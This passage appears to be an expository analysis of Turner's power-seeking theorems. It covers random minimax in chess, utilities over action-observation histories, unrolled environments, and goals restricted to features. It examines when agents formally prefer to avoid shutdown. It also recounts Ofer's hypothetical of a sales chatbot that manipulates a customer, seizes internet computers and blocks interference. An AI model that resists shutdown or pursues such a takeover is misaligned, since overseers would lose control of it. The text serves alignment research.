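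The finding that deeper search worked even on evaluations with no content was surprising partly because theory had predicted the opposite. In *The Nature of Minimax Search*, Beal (1999) recalls that he and others analysed simple models of minimax around 1980 and found that searching deeper should make evaluations slightly worse, even though programmers could see that it worked.

### Mobility and the number of replies

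The usual explanation is that random scores favour mobility, the chess term for having many moves available. The more positions a player can choose between, the higher the best random score among them is likely to be. Beal (1994), in *An Answer*, a reply to a reader's question about the experiment, says that the scores "basically respond to the number of moves available". He adds that the random search reflects mobility at every depth it examines, whereas a program that simply counted the moves in its final positions would measure mobility only there. He suspects that for very deep searches the random scores might do even better than such a count.

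Levene and Fenner worked out the mathematics in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* (2001). To keep it manageable, they assumed that after any given first move, all positions at the same depth have the same number of continuations.

At a depth of one ply, each available move leads to one randomly scored position, so every move is equally likely to be chosen. This matches the pixel environment with $h = 1$.

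At two plies, the program also considers the opponent's replies. Suppose one move leaves the opponent two replies and another leaves four. The program chooses the move whose worst reply scores higher. The lowest of the six random scores falls among the four replies with probability 4/6, so the program chooses the move with two replies two times in three. The arithmetic is the same as for Pac-Man's fruits, but here the program tends to avoid the larger set because the opponent chooses from it.

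At three plies, the program's own next move matters as well. In one of Levene and Fenner's examples, the program has two first moves, each leading to six final positions. After move $a$, the opponent has two replies, and the program then has three moves after either reply. After move $b$, the opponent has three replies, and the program then has two moves after each. When each final position scores either 1 or 2 at random, $a$ is among the best moves with probability 3691/4096, or 90%, and $b$ with probability 2283/4096, or 56%. (These add up to more than 100% because the moves often tie.) If the scores come from a continuous range, so that ties practically never happen, $a$ is the better move about 75% of the time.

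Levene and Fenner prove a general result of this kind, which they call the domination theorem. If move A never gives the opponent more choice than move B does, and never gives the program less, the program is at least as likely to choose A as B. It is strictly more likely to choose A if the amount of choice differs anywhere.

This explains which moves the program prefers, but not why it wins. To explain that, Levene and Fenner also assume that a move is better the more it restricts the opponent and the less it restricts the player's own later choices. They consider this reasonable for chess and Othello, and cite an earlier analysis of grandmaster games in which mobility correlated with winning. Their proof that a deeper search helps requires stronger assumptions, including that the search is at least two plies deeper and that good and bad moves differ enough in mobility.

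Beal expected the effect in nearly all games that people like to play, but saw a difficulty with Go. The number of legal moves in Go roughly equals the number of empty points on the board. It is about the same for both players and falls steadily whoever is winning, so preferring more moves gives little guidance. He thought the effect would appear if the program also counted captured stones, but he had not tested this.

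### Differences between chess and history utilities

The chess experiments show that random values can favour flexibility once an agent looks far enough ahead, which is also the central point of the pixel example. But the experiments are weaker evidence about utilities over histories than this similarity suggests.

If the program made all the choices itself, with no opponent, moves $a$ and $b$ above would each be best half the time, since each leads to six positions. With an opponent, random minimax can be more likely to choose a branch with fewer final positions. Levene and Fenner show this by changing move $b$ so that it leaves the opponent only one reply, after which the program has two moves. Move $a$ still leads to six positions, but $b$ now leads to two. A program making all the choices itself would choose $a$ 75% of the time. The minimax program instead chooses $b$ with a probability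 of about 55% when ties are practically impossible, because limiting the opponent to one reply outweighs the extra positions that $a$ offers.

The random numbers also belong to positions a few plies ahead, not to complete games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same chess position, but a history utility could assign them different values. (Levene and Fenner's model treats all final positions as distinct.) And the program draws new numbers each time it searches, so it has no fixed goal throughout the game. An agent with a history utility keeps its options open in order to reach one particular history, and will give up any option that this history doesn't require. The chess program never starts giving up options for the sake of a fixed goal, because its preferences change before each move. That may make it more persistent in seeking mobility than an agent with a fixed random goal.

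The effect depends entirely on variation in the number of legal moves from one chess position to the next. Levene and Fenner point out that if every position offered the same number of moves, all first moves would be equally likely. A surviving agent in the pixel environment always has the same number of moves, since it can flip any pixel at every step. Only the first choice is unequal, and that inequality is far greater than any in chess. The closest case in chess is Levene and Fenner's treatment of finished games. They extend each finished game with dummy moves, one per ply, up to the full search depth, which gives it a single continuation like the frozen image after death.

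Informal tests by chess programmers suggest that how a program divides its search among lines of play matters too. Modern programs search promising lines more deeply and abandon others early. In *Questions for the Stockfish team*, a 2010 discussion on a chess programming forum, Shawul gave the program Crafty a purely random evaluation and left this selective search on. Crafty scored 59.5 points out of 300 against TSCP, a simple program. It scored 122 out of 300 with a built-in setting that makes the evaluation 99% random and turns selective search off.

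Crafty's developer Robert Hyatt, posting as bob in the same discussion, had claimed that the program played at 1800 Elo or better with a random evaluation, roughly the level of a strong club player. He blamed the poor first result on the selective search. The random scores are supposed to reflect the number of branches, and the selective search cuts off many of them. His explanation is plausible, but the two tests also differed in the remaining 1% of real evaluation. Neither test controlled for the ability to see checkmates coming, as Beal and Smith did, so we cannot tell from the scores how much of the program's strength came from mobility.

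## Utilities that also record actions

In the two-by-two pixel environment, flipping pixel 1 first leaves one observation history reachable, and flipping pixel 2 first leaves 16. After flipping pixel 1, the dead agent still chooses a pixel at each step, but its choices no longer change what it observes. If the history also includes the agent's actions, those choices produce different histories.

### Sixteen histories on each side

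Suppose the agent has four buttons, one for each pixel, and presses one at each of three steps. These four episodes show what the action-observation history adds:

| Buttons pressed | Images | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1000, 1000, 1000 | dead |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1000, 1000, 1000 | dead |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0100, 0110, 0111 | alive |
| 2, 4, 3 | 0100, 0101, 0111 | alive |

The first two episodes have the same observation history but different action-observation histories. After pressing button 1, the agent can choose its next two presses in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, and each gives a separate history. The same is true after button 2, so the comparison is now 16 histories against 16. In Turner's larger case, with 10,000 pixels and 50 steps, there are $10^{196}$ histories on each side.

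In a deterministic environment, the presses determine the images, so a list of presses identifies the whole history. There are therefore 16 histories after each first press, whether the webcam shows a blank wall or the entire universe.

Turner proves the equality by pairing each history that begins with button 1 with the history that begins with button 2 and has the same later presses, so that 1, 3, 4 is paired with 2, 3, 4. He then exchanges the two utilities within every pair. If the best of these 32 histories began with button 1, the best one now begins with button 2, and vice versa. The exchange never turns two different permuted versions of a utility function into the same one, so equally many versions favour each button, whichever utility function we start with.

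If all the utilities differ, button 1 is a better first press than button 2 in exactly half of the versions. The same argument applies to any two buttons, so each of the four is the best first press in a quarter of the versions.

### Random twitching

Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for these utilities will tend to look like random twitching. If we draw a utility for each of the 64 histories independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each sequence of three presses is best with probability 1/64. This is the same as if the agent had rolled a four-sided die at each step, so seeing the first two presses doesn't help predict the third.

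The agent would press the same buttons again if it had the same utility function, so it is not acting at random. It also does very well by that function. The highest of 64 such draws averages about 0.98, while an agent that chose buttons at random would average 0.5.

Utilities over observation histories produce equally erratic behaviour once the agent has survived the first step, but they make the agent less likely to press button 1 first. It does so in one case out of 49 with a random utility over observation histories, compared with one in four with a random utility over action-observation histories.

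When the history includes actions, death also doesn't reduce the agent's power, measured as average optimal value. The best history the agent can still reach is worth 16/17 on average whether it dies or survives, because a dead agent can no longer affect the image but can still choose among 16 histories that can differ in utility. If utility depends only on observations, the average is 1/2 after death and 16/17 after survival.

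This result answers the question that Shah's argument left open. When utility functions are defined over action-observation histories in a deterministic environment, those that reward twitching are as common as those that reward anything else.

Turner thinks this suggests that agents tend to keep options open because they care about observations or states of the world rather than about actions. He mentions approval-directed agents as an approach that focuses on actions. These agents take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. But the count does not show that such an agent would accept shutdown, because an overseer's ratings are not random numbers attached to histories. If the overseer rates actions by their expected consequences, the ratings may favour keeping options open.

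### What the equality depends on

Turner's result needs a deterministic environment, because a swap can fail when an option is a gamble, as with Pac-Man's coin toss.

The result also holds only if utilities are unrestricted. The swap can turn a function that ranks the button sequence 2, 3, 4 highest into one that ranks 1, 3, 4 highest, so the class of functions must include both. The second function ranks pressing buttons 3 and 4 after death above any other two presses, even though the buttons no longer do anything. Few people would give a machine such a goal. If we consider only functions that ignore the buttons, all 16 histories after death must have the same utility, and the preference for survival returns.

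Finally, the history must include the same number of possible actions at every step, including after death. Turner's model guarantees this because the agent keeps taking actions from the same fixed set even after it dies.

For the corridor robot from earlier, how often each first move is best depends on what counts as an action. The robot starts in the Middle, and pushing against an end wall leaves it where it is. If the history includes these useless pushes, the robot has nine action-observation histories after each first move, so each first move is best in a third of the versions.

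Now suppose that the robot's controls do not offer a move into a wall. The robot then has three options in the Middle and two at either end. Moving left first leaves five histories, moving right first leaves five, and staying leaves seven. If all the utilities differ, staying in the Middle is now best in 7/17 of the versions, or 41%, and each of the other moves is best in 29%. The corridor and the positions the robot can reach are the same as before. The only change is that pushing against a wall no longer counts as a separate action from staying put.

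An action can also increase the number of options. In the previous section, the pixel agent could gain direct control of the webcam's output and display any of 16 images at each later step. If gaining control increases the number of buttons from four to 16, the agent has 256 histories after doing so and 16 after an ordinary first press. But if the control panel had 16 buttons from the beginning, 12 of which did nothing until the agent gained control, there would be 256 histories after either first action. The agent would have the same influence on the webcam with either control panel.

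### When shutdown ends the record

Suppose shutdown stops the agent from acting at all. After it presses button 1, the history contains no more presses, and the image stays at 1000. This leaves one action-observation history after death and 16 after survival, the same as with observation histories, so the preference for survival returns in full.

Intermediate cases follow the same pattern. If $k$ of the four buttons still register after the agent presses button 1, and all four register after it presses button 2, the numbers of histories are $k^{T-1}$ and $4^{T-1}$ for an episode of $T$ steps. When all the utilities differ, the share of versions that favour button 2 is

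$$\frac{4^{T-1}}{k^{T-1}+4^{T-1}}.$$

| Buttons that still register after button 1 | Histories after button 1, three steps | Histories after button 2, three steps | Share favouring button 2, three steps | Ratio over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 16 | 64% | 1.3 million to 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 80% | 560 trillion to 1 |
| 1 or none | 1 | 16 | 94.1% | $3 \times 10^{29}$ to 1 |

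(One button gives the same count as none, because an agent with only one option at each step has only one possible history.)

The formula has the same form as the one for partial loss of control over pixels, where $k$ was the number of pixels the agent could still flip. Here $k$ is the number of buttons whose presses still affect the history, whether or not they flip anything.

Turner's post does not work out this case. The figures follow from the set-up without a new theorem, since the same counting argument applies to the shorter list of histories. In a debate elsewhere with the commenter Ofer, Turner did make the underlying point that the usual arguments for avoiding death fail only if something keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been blown up. Ofer had already accepted that a world in which the agent can lose its influence lacks the regular structure that makes all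 options equal.

Which count applies to a real machine depends on what someone switches off. If they cut the power to a robot's motors, its computer may keep issuing commands, and a utility function that depends on those commands can still distinguish thousands of histories. If they cut the power to the computer, the commands stop. For utilities over action-observation histories, the count therefore implies no general preference against losing the motors but a very strong one against losing the computer. A utility over only what the robot's camera sees could easily give a strong preference against both.

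A temporary interruption has a smaller effect than shutdown. If a switch stops the four-button agent from acting for ten steps and then restores full control, the agent loses ten factors of four, so the ratio against pressing the switch is about a million to one, however long the episode lasts. A delay before shutdown matters much less. If the agent gets one more press before shutdown in a 50-step episode, it has four possible histories after pressing button 1 instead of one, compared with about $3 \times 10^{29}$ if it survives.

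### Unrolling an environment

The debate between Ofer and Turner preceded the August 2021 post and concerned rewards on states. Ofer described a method, which Ofer called unrolling, that adds a list of all the agent's past actions to the state. This turns any environment with a fixed set of actions into one where Turner's theory implies no preference for keeping options open.

This log doesn't affect anything else. Two routes that lead to the same state in the original environment lead to different states in the unrolled environment, because their logs differ. The unrolled environment is therefore a tree in which every state has the same number of branches and no two branches rejoin. If we draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, an agent with an unlimited future has equal power in every state.

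Ofer was criticizing the theory, not concluding that agents in such an environment would accept shutdown. Anyone can add a log to any environment, however large, and the log is a tiny part of the state. Ofer thought it made no sense that adding one could stop instrumental convergence from applying.

Turner agreed that one can unroll any environment this way and that most reward functions over the unrolled states favour no particular action, but he disagreed about what this meant. The log does not change what any existing goal recommends, but it greatly enlarges the set of possible goals.

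The three-step pixel environment can illustrate his reply. Suppose reward depends only on the final state, which consists of the image and a light that shows whether the agent is alive. Pressing button 1 leads to one final state, while pressing button 2 can lead to any of seven. If all the rewards differ, 7/8 of the versions favour button 2.

Adding the log splits the single dead state into 16. It also splits the seven living states into 16, because several sequences of presses can produce the same image. Each original reward function still exists in the unrolled environment, where it gives the same reward to states that differ only in their logs and favours the same first press as before. But the unrolled environment also allows many other reward functions that depend on the log. When we permute rewards freely among all the logged states, we include those functions, and equally many of the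 permuted versions favour each button.

Turner therefore said that an even spread of rewards over the original states becomes a highly structured one in the unrolled environment. The goals people want to give an agent are structured too, so he still expected agents to keep their options open in practice.

A structured goal can also refer to actions. For example, a utility function could give 0 to every history in which the agent presses a forbidden button, and give every other history a positive score that depends on the last image. Whatever those positive scores are, the agent survives if button 1 is the forbidden one, but dies if buttons 2, 3 and 4 are all forbidden at the first step, so structure alone doesn't guarantee a preference for survival.

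### Which model is the right one

If adding a log can remove the tendency, someone has to decide whether to include the log in the model. Ofer had argued that the theorems depend on a subjective choice of this kind. One apparent state could be a million states that seem alike to us, and an action that leads there would then leave a million outcomes open.

Turner replied with the example of Pac-Man, where the game-over screen after a ghost catches Pac-Man is one state. Treating that screen as five googolplex different states would make most reward functions favour dying at once, but Turner said that this description is false and that we can check it. The designer chooses what information the agent receives as its state and which actions it can send, and the way the game works then determines the rest of the model. An agent that receives only the screen cannot have a reward function that distinguishes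 between identical game-over screens.

Whether the model should include an action log also depends on what the agent's reward function can read. If the function reads only the current camera image, the model should have no log, even if a technician keeps one in the next room. If it can read a full transcript of the agent's commands, the model must include that transcript.

Adam Shimi, another researcher, objected that this moves the choice to how the environment is encoded. A designer could encode Pac-Man with three states, for the start, being caught by the ghost and living happily ever after. Going towards safety would then lead to no more options than going towards the ghost. Turner accepted that many encodings are possible. He claimed that predictions should start from the agents that people are likely to build and the rewards they are likely to give each kind of agent. This makes the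 choice of model an empirical matter, but it also means that we cannot tell from the theorem alone whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

Ofer then asked why an explicit log should be special. If a robot works in a room with a security camera and the recording is part of the state, the recording contains the same information as a log. Turner answered that the camera stops providing this information when the robot is destroyed. After that, all the robot's choices lead to the same recording, so the ordinary arguments for survival apply.

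Ofer replied that the robot could instead be shut in a box with the camera still running. It couldn't affect anything outside, which is much like being dead if the box is a small part of the world, but the recording would show every movement it made inside. With four possible movements at each step and two steps left, the robot can produce 16 recordings in the box. It can also produce 16 outside if it has the same four movements there, so the number of recordings doesn't favor staying out of the box.

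This example exposes a limit of counting over unrestricted utilities. Moving an arm inside a box and moving it to redirect a river each add one distinguishable history, and each history has the same chance of being ranked highest. Turner called the camera example interesting but left the exchange soon afterwards. He and Ofer thought that a realistic weighting of goals might restore instrumental convergence, perhaps by favouring simpler goals. Ofer pointed out that few simple goals depend on the action history. Turner was less sure that simplicity would have this effect, because a goal like "the log begins with these four actions" is also simple.

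### An agent whose world is a text string

Ofer's main example was a sales chatbot. An episode is one conversation with a customer, and the state is all the text either of them has written. Ofer asked whether the state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window. If it does, the chatbot has equal power in every state.

Suppose the chatbot can send one of ten messages at each of five turns. One possible first message is so rude that the customer leaves. If the transcript continues anyway, the chatbot can still produce $10^4$ different transcripts, as many as after a polite message. If the transcript ends when the customer leaves, the rude message leaves one transcript and a polite one leaves at least 10,000. Nearly all permuted versions then favour keeping the customer in the conversation. (The customer's replies do not increase either number, because in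 a deterministic world they depend only on what the chatbot writes.)

Turner agreed that if the transcript never closes, there is nothing that most goals favour. Ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot could still manipulate the customer, take control of resources and stop people from interfering. To make this precise, Ofer proposed a model in which the state gives the position of every atom in an Earth-like world. At each step, the agent chooses a text string, which appears at a fixed place in that world. The agent itself is not a computer inside the world.

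This last assumption avoids a difficulty that Ofer raised about ordinary agents. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of its environment. If someone turns that computer off, the standard model still requires a next action from the agent, but it is unclear what that action would be. In Ofer's text-string world, nobody can stop the strings from appearing.

Ofer supposed that the agent is rewarded for the money a customer pays over a long period. Some string might manipulate the customer into starting a process that takes over most of the computers on the internet and then has a bank send trillions of dollars to the company. A bank employee might notice and shut down the compromised system, so the best string would also prevent that. The agent therefore has a reason to stop people from interfering with its plan, even though they cannot interfere with its ability to write.

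Turner accepted that the best policy for this reward could be very complicated. But he used "instrumental convergence" to mean something that most reward functions favour, and he saw no reason for most of them to favour a takeover here. No event in the world can change the number of strings the agent can write. If every sequence of strings leads to its own state, the Earth-like model has the same structure as a row of empty slots that the agent fills with one string at a time. Nobody would expect most goals about how the slots are filled to involve taking over the world, so most goals in the Earth-like model can't favour it either.

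Both can be right, as a small example shows. Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible scripts, ten of which lead to a takeover. If the goal is to collect as much money as possible, one of those ten might well be best. But if all 1,000 scripts have different utilities and we permute those utilities in every possible way, a takeover script is best in exactly 1% of the permutations. That figure depends only on how many takeover scripts there are, so it would be the same if the ten scripts led to a typing error instead.

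Turner's argument is correct for his definition. Ofer used the term in Bostrom's looser sense, which concerns a wide range of final goals, and wanted to weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them. The equal count provides little reassurance about the AIs we are likely to meet. A designer who asks for money picks a goal that depends on what happens in the world, and the permutations mostly produce goals that have nothing to do with money.

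### Reversible worlds

In Turner's examples, action-observation histories remove the power-seeking tendency because different action sequences never lead to the same history. He noted that a fully observed world with reversible dynamics is in basically the same situation, because each action sequence would lead to its own world state at every time step. Ofer made a similar remark about deterministic, reversible environments, but added an exception for cases where several actions cause the same change.

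Flipping pixels is reversible in the sense that if we know the current image and which pixel the agent flipped last, we can recover the previous image by flipping that pixel back. But different action sequences can still lead to the same state. Starting from 0000, flipping pixels 2 and 3 in either order gives 0110. If there were no way to die, the 64 possible sequences of three flips would end in only eight different images.

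This overlap doesn't matter for utilities over complete observation histories, because the two orders produce different intermediate images, 0100 in one case and 0010 in the other. All 64 sequences would therefore have different observation histories, again 16 for each first flip. This works because each possible flip at a given moment leads to a different next image, whether or not flips are reversible.

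A world can be fully observable and reversible for each action and still strongly favour survival. An example is Turner's version of the original pixel environment, which he turns into a Markov decision process by adding a clock and a light that shows whether the agent is alive. After death, each press moves the clock forward and changes nothing else. We can always work out the previous state from the current state and the last press. Yet all four presses after death have the same effect, so there is still one observation history after death and 16 after survival. Ofer's exception covers this case, but Turner's note does not.

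If utility depends only on the current state, the requirement is much stricter. The current state must determine the entire sequence of actions, so each state must determine both the previous state and the action taken there. This is impossible in a world with a fixed, finite set of states if the agent always has two or more actions. With $N$ states and $m$ actions, there are $N \times m$ combinations of state and action, and each would need its own next state, but only $N$ states exist. The pixel environment has 16 images and four flips, so 64 combinations have to share 16 images.

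The number of possible states must therefore grow during the episode. With four actions, there must be at least $4^T$ possible states after $T$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ after 50. An action log provides this growth because each step adds an entry. Over an unlimited future, the log would need infinitely many states, so the 2021 theorem, which assumes finitely many, does not apply to the unrolled environment.

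Ofer thought a sufficiently complex physical world might plausibly have this property without an explicit log, because the positions of its atoms could contain enough traces to reconstruct everything the agent had done. That would require every action to leave a permanent trace, which is a strong assumption. Even then, the preference would disappear only for utilities that could depend on all those traces.

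Most agents observe very little of their world. Turner pointed out that without full observation, reversible dynamics are not enough to remove the tendency, because different sequences of actions can look the same to the agent. Suppose pressing button 1 first no longer kills the pixel agent but turns its webcam towards a blank wall. The agent can still flip pixels, and a machine behind the wall keeps a perfect log of its presses. For a utility over what the agent observes, pressing button 1 first still leaves only one possible observation history.

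If the agent presses button 2 first, the webcam keeps facing the image. If the webcam shows only pixels 1 and 2, flipping pixel 3 looks the same as flipping pixel 4, so the agent can distinguish three results at each later step. There are then 3 × 3 = 9 possible observation histories after pressing button 2, and 90% of the versions favour that button if all the utilities differ. With a full view, there would be 16 histories.

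Turner also noted that any utility over action-observation histories can be rewritten as a utility over observation histories by including the agent's last action in its next observation. In this example, a display in view of the webcam could show the number of the last button pressed. If the display stayed in view after the webcam turned to the wall, the agent would have 16 observation histories after either button.

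## Utilities restricted to certain features of a history

A webcam that shows only two of the four pixels reduces the number of histories an agent can tell apart. A goal can have a similar effect even if the agent sees all four pixels. If utility depends only on whether pixel 3 is black in the last image, any two histories that agree on this have the same utility, however else they differ.

### Counting distinguishable outcomes

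Let $f(h)$ be the relevant features of a history $h$. A utility function restricted to those features has the form $u(h)=v(f(h))$, where $v$ assigns a number to each possible combination of features. Histories with the same features count as a single outcome, so we permute utilities among combinations of features instead of among whole histories.

Merging histories often means that both actions can lead to the same outcome. In the pixel environment, pixel 3 stays white if the agent dies at the first step, but it can finish white or black if the agent survives. A utility function that gives 1 to black and 0 to white therefore favours survival, while one with these values swapped is indifferent between survival and death.

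More generally, suppose action $A$ leaves $N_A$ distinguishable outcomes reachable, action $B$ leaves $N_B$, and $m$ of these are reachable either way. If all the utilities differ, each of the $N_A+N_B-m$ outcomes is best in equally many versions. The ratio of versions that strictly favour $B$ to versions that strictly favour $A$ is therefore

$$(N_B-m):(N_A-m),$$

and the versions that rank a shared outcome highest are indifferent. This assumes that $v$ can give any number to any outcome, which is not true of every kind of goal.

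### Five levels of detail

The table gives this count for Turner's smaller example, which has four pixels, 50 steps and, as before, a white starting image. Each row includes all the information in the rows above it.

| What utility can depend on | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share favouring pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent is alive | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Number of black pixels in the last image | 1 | 3 | 75% |
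| Last image, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 8 (Turner: 16) | 89% (Turner: 94%) |
| Every image | 1 | $4^{49}$ | all but about 3 in $10^{30}$ |
| Every image and every button press | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | 50% |

(The shares assume that all the utilities differ.)

A surviving agent can reach eight possible last images, not the 16 that Turner gives. His figure is the number of ways to colour four pixels black or white. But the agent starts from a white image and flips exactly one pixel at each step, so after 50 steps the number of black pixels must be even. Only eight of the 16 images have zero, two or four black pixels, and the agent can reach all eight.

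A different starting image or an odd number of steps would still leave at most eight possible final images. The agent could reach all 16 if it could also flip nothing, but this would also raise the number of observation histories after survival from $4^{49}$ to $5^{49}$. The correction lowers the share from 16/17 to 8/9 and does not affect Turner's comparison with full histories.

As the goal depends on more detail, the share climbs from a half to almost one, then drops back to a half. Adding detail can never reduce the number of outcomes on either side, so its effect depends on which side gains more. Recording every image instead of only the last one splits the eight living outcomes into $4^{49}$ and leaves death with one. Recording the button presses as well splits the single dead outcome into $4^{49}$ but adds no living outcomes, because the images in those outcomes already reveal every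 press.

The features that determine utility can also be more detailed after death than after survival. Suppose a recorder starts logging button presses only when the agent dies, and utility depends only on the recording. There are then $4^{49}$ possible outcomes if the agent dies and one if it survives, so nearly every version of the utility function favours dying.

Turner describes the tendency as nonexistent for utilities over action-observation histories, strong for utilities over observation histories and moderate for rewards on states. Each of these classes ignores something that the one before it includes, and the effect depends on which histories this merges. Ignoring actions merges histories in which the agent dies, which strengthens the preference for survival, but ignoring everything before the final state weakens that preference because it merges histories in which the agent survives.

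### Why rewards on states give a weaker tendency

Turner compares history utilities with state-based rewards using his version of the pixel environment with a clock and a light that shows whether the agent is alive. After step 50, the agent stays in its final state forever.

Turner assumes an agent that maximises average reward, so only the final state matters, even though the reward function can give a different number to each image at each time.

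The length of the episode therefore hardly matters for the small image. After 500 steps, the surviving agent still has eight possible final states, while the number of observation histories has grown to $4^{499}$.

The tendency is moderate only by comparison. With Turner's 10,000 pixels and 50 steps, a surviving agent can produce about $10^{133}$ different final images. This is far fewer than the $10^{196}$ observation histories, mainly because 49 different flips produce the same final image in any order. These images still vastly outnumber the single image left after death.

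Turner suggests that giving a random utility over observation histories to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, might be far more dangerous than giving a random reward function to an optimal reinforcement learner. In the small pixel environment, about one reward function in nine favours death over flipping pixel 2, compared with about three history utilities in $10^{30}$. In the large environment, both kinds of agent almost always choose to survive, so the difference would hardly matter in practice.

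The discount rate also affects how much of the history counts. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent with a discount rate of zero considers only the reward of the next state. For such an agent, two actions that lead to different states are equally likely to be best if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

A two-step version of the pixel environment shows what happens at discount rates between 0 and 1. Flipping pixel 1 leaves one possible final state, and flipping pixel 2 leaves four. Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. When the discount rate is close to 0, the better choice depends almost entirely on the first image, and survival is better half the time. As the rate approaches 1, the choice depends almost entirely on the final state, and survival is better 80% of the time. At a discount rate of 1/2, the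 first image counts as much as all repetitions of the final state combined, and survival is better about 71% of the time.

### Goals built from a few features

Turner's January 2022 post addresses the objection that nobody can specify a separate number for every outcome. People reward machines for things they can observe, such as Pac-Man eating dots or a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. Most permutations of such a goal would give high reward to one state and low reward to a similar one, with no simple rule to explain the difference.

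His first example has six squares. From the starting square, the agent can go left to a blank square and then to a triangle, or right to a blank square and then to a circle or a star. It can stay on a square indefinitely, and it maximises average reward.

If every square has its own reward, the agent can settle on any one of two squares on the left or three on the right. The right contains only one full copy of the left, so the theorem guarantees that at least half of the permuted versions favour going right. Counting the outcomes directly gives 3/5, which Turner had only conjectured.

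Now suppose that reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. The reward function has three weights, one each for the triangle, the circle and the star, and a blank square is always worth 0. The two blank squares now count as the same outcome, which leaves one shape on the left and two on the right. Turner concludes that at least 2/3 of the permuted versions of the reward function favour going right, at least weakly, which is a stronger tendency than without the restriction.

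The sign of the weights matters here too. If the three weights differ and the largest is positive, the largest belongs to the triangle in a third of the versions and to the circle or star in the rest. If all three are negative, the agent avoids the shapes and stays on a blank square. It can do that on either side, so in every version it is indifferent between left and right.

Restricting the goal can also weaken the tendency. Turner mentions features that record only whether the agent is alive or dead. With these features the ratio is one to one, even if it is a thousand to one for unrestricted rewards.

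Turner also gives a condition under which a swap of states carries over to features. Swapping the states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping those. The shapes satisfy this condition. If we swap the triangle square with the circle square, the agent's position changes from triangle to circle, so we read off "circle". If we read off "triangle" first and then swap the two labels, we also get "circle".

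### Coordinates and the limits of relabelling

In Turner's next examples, the features are the coordinates of the agent's square. The reward for standing at $(x, y)$ is $\alpha_1x+\alpha_2y$, so the designer chooses only two weights.

On the first map, going up leads only to $(0, 1)$, while going right gives access to $(1, 0)$ and some other squares. If going up is strictly better, then $\alpha_2$ is larger than $\alpha_1$. Swapping the weights then makes $(1, 0)$ worth more than $(0, 1)$, so going right becomes strictly better. For example, the weights $(-1, 2)$ favour going up and $(2, -1)$ favour going right. Going right is therefore at least as good as going up for at least half of the versions.

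The argument fails for the second map, even though the map looks just as symmetrical. Going left leads to $(-1, 0)$ and then $(-1, -1)$, while going right leads to $(1, 0)$ and then $(1, 1)$. Each side has two squares where the agent can stay. But exchanging $x$ and $y$ cannot turn a negative coordinate into a positive one, so no relabelling of the features maps the squares on one side to those on the other.

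If both weights are $-1$, the squares on the left are worth 1 and 2, and those on the right are worth $-1$ and $-2$. The agent goes left, and exchanging the two equal weights changes nothing. The agent also goes left for any other two negative weights, and it goes right for any two positive weights. The theorem does not apply, because some orbits lie entirely on one side.

We can still work out which way the agent goes. The best square on the right beats the best on the left exactly when

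$$2\alpha_1+\alpha_2>0.$$

Reversing the sign of both weights therefore reverses the agent's choice. If every pair of weights is as likely as the pair with both signs reversed, each direction is better equally often. So this environment does have a symmetry, but it is a change of sign rather than a relabelling.

Counting outcomes is also no longer reliable here. With a weighted sum, the values of $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ determine the values of the other squares, so an agent that can reach more squares does not necessarily have a better chance of reaching the best one.

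### Negative weights in StarCraft and Minecraft

Turner then applies the idea to reinforcement learning in video games. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other. Turner imagines training an agent with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game. He keeps the opponent's strategy and the training method fixed and varies only the weights. He did not run an experiment, so these are predictions about what training would produce:

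- If all the weights are zero, training changes nothing. The agent keeps playing as it did when its network was random, and soon loses.
- If all the weights are negative, it learns to get rid of its resources and collect no more. Once it has none, it doesn't matter to its reward whether it loses the game.
- If any weight is positive, it learns to gather as much of that resource as possible, which requires it to survive and expand.

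Permuting a goal's weights doesn't change how many are positive or negative. Every permuted version of a goal with a positive weight therefore has one too, while no permuted version of a goal with only negative weights rewards gathering resources. Whether the agent seeks power depends on which of these two kinds of goal the designer chose.

Minecraft, where players mine and build in an open world, is similar. The reward depends on the weighted amounts of iron ore and coal the agent has stored in chests near its starting point after two in-game days. If either weight is positive, a sufficiently good learning process should produce an agent that tends to stay alive. If both are negative, the agent avoids storing either resource. If the chests also start empty, almost anything else it does earns the same reward, so it learns very little.

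Turner acknowledges that we could have worked out most of this without the theory. The examples are useful mainly for showing how much depends on the signs of the weights.

A reader of the post questioned the claim about negative weights. If the game started with a large stock of resources, an agent that wanted to end with none might first build factories to spend them faster. It might also attack its opponent to prevent interference. Turner agreed that other games could create such incentives and said he had not meant the claim to be general. In ordinary StarCraft II, players start with so few resources that building one or two units uses them up.

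The objection seems right, though limited. A negative weight reverses what the agent wants to have at the end, but the agent may still need control to get there. Another commenter made a similar point about a chess variant in which each player tries to force the other to deliver checkmate. A dominant position helps in that game too, because a player needs one to force the opponent's moves.

The reader also asked whether building factories should count as power-seeking if it leaves fewer long-term options open. Turner replied that it looks like power-seeking because real agents cannot foresee every future, so they benefit from situations with more opportunities they can find. He thought that a version of the power measure for imperfect agents, which he and his colleagues give in an appendix, matches this intuition.

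Turner and Tadepalli avoid the problem of signs in their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge by considering only positive weights. In one case, the reward is a weighted count of the items the agent holds at the end. If the agent stays in the first room, it can finish with nothing or with a key. If it can explore three more rooms, it can also finish with a sword, or with both a sword and a key.

They argue that if training produces an agent that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two weights should then produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. (A perfect maximiser would always leave, because with positive weights a sword and a key are worth more than a key alone.) If both weights were negative, swapping them would not have this effect, because the agent would do best to finish with nothing, which it can do without leaving the first room.

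### The closure condition

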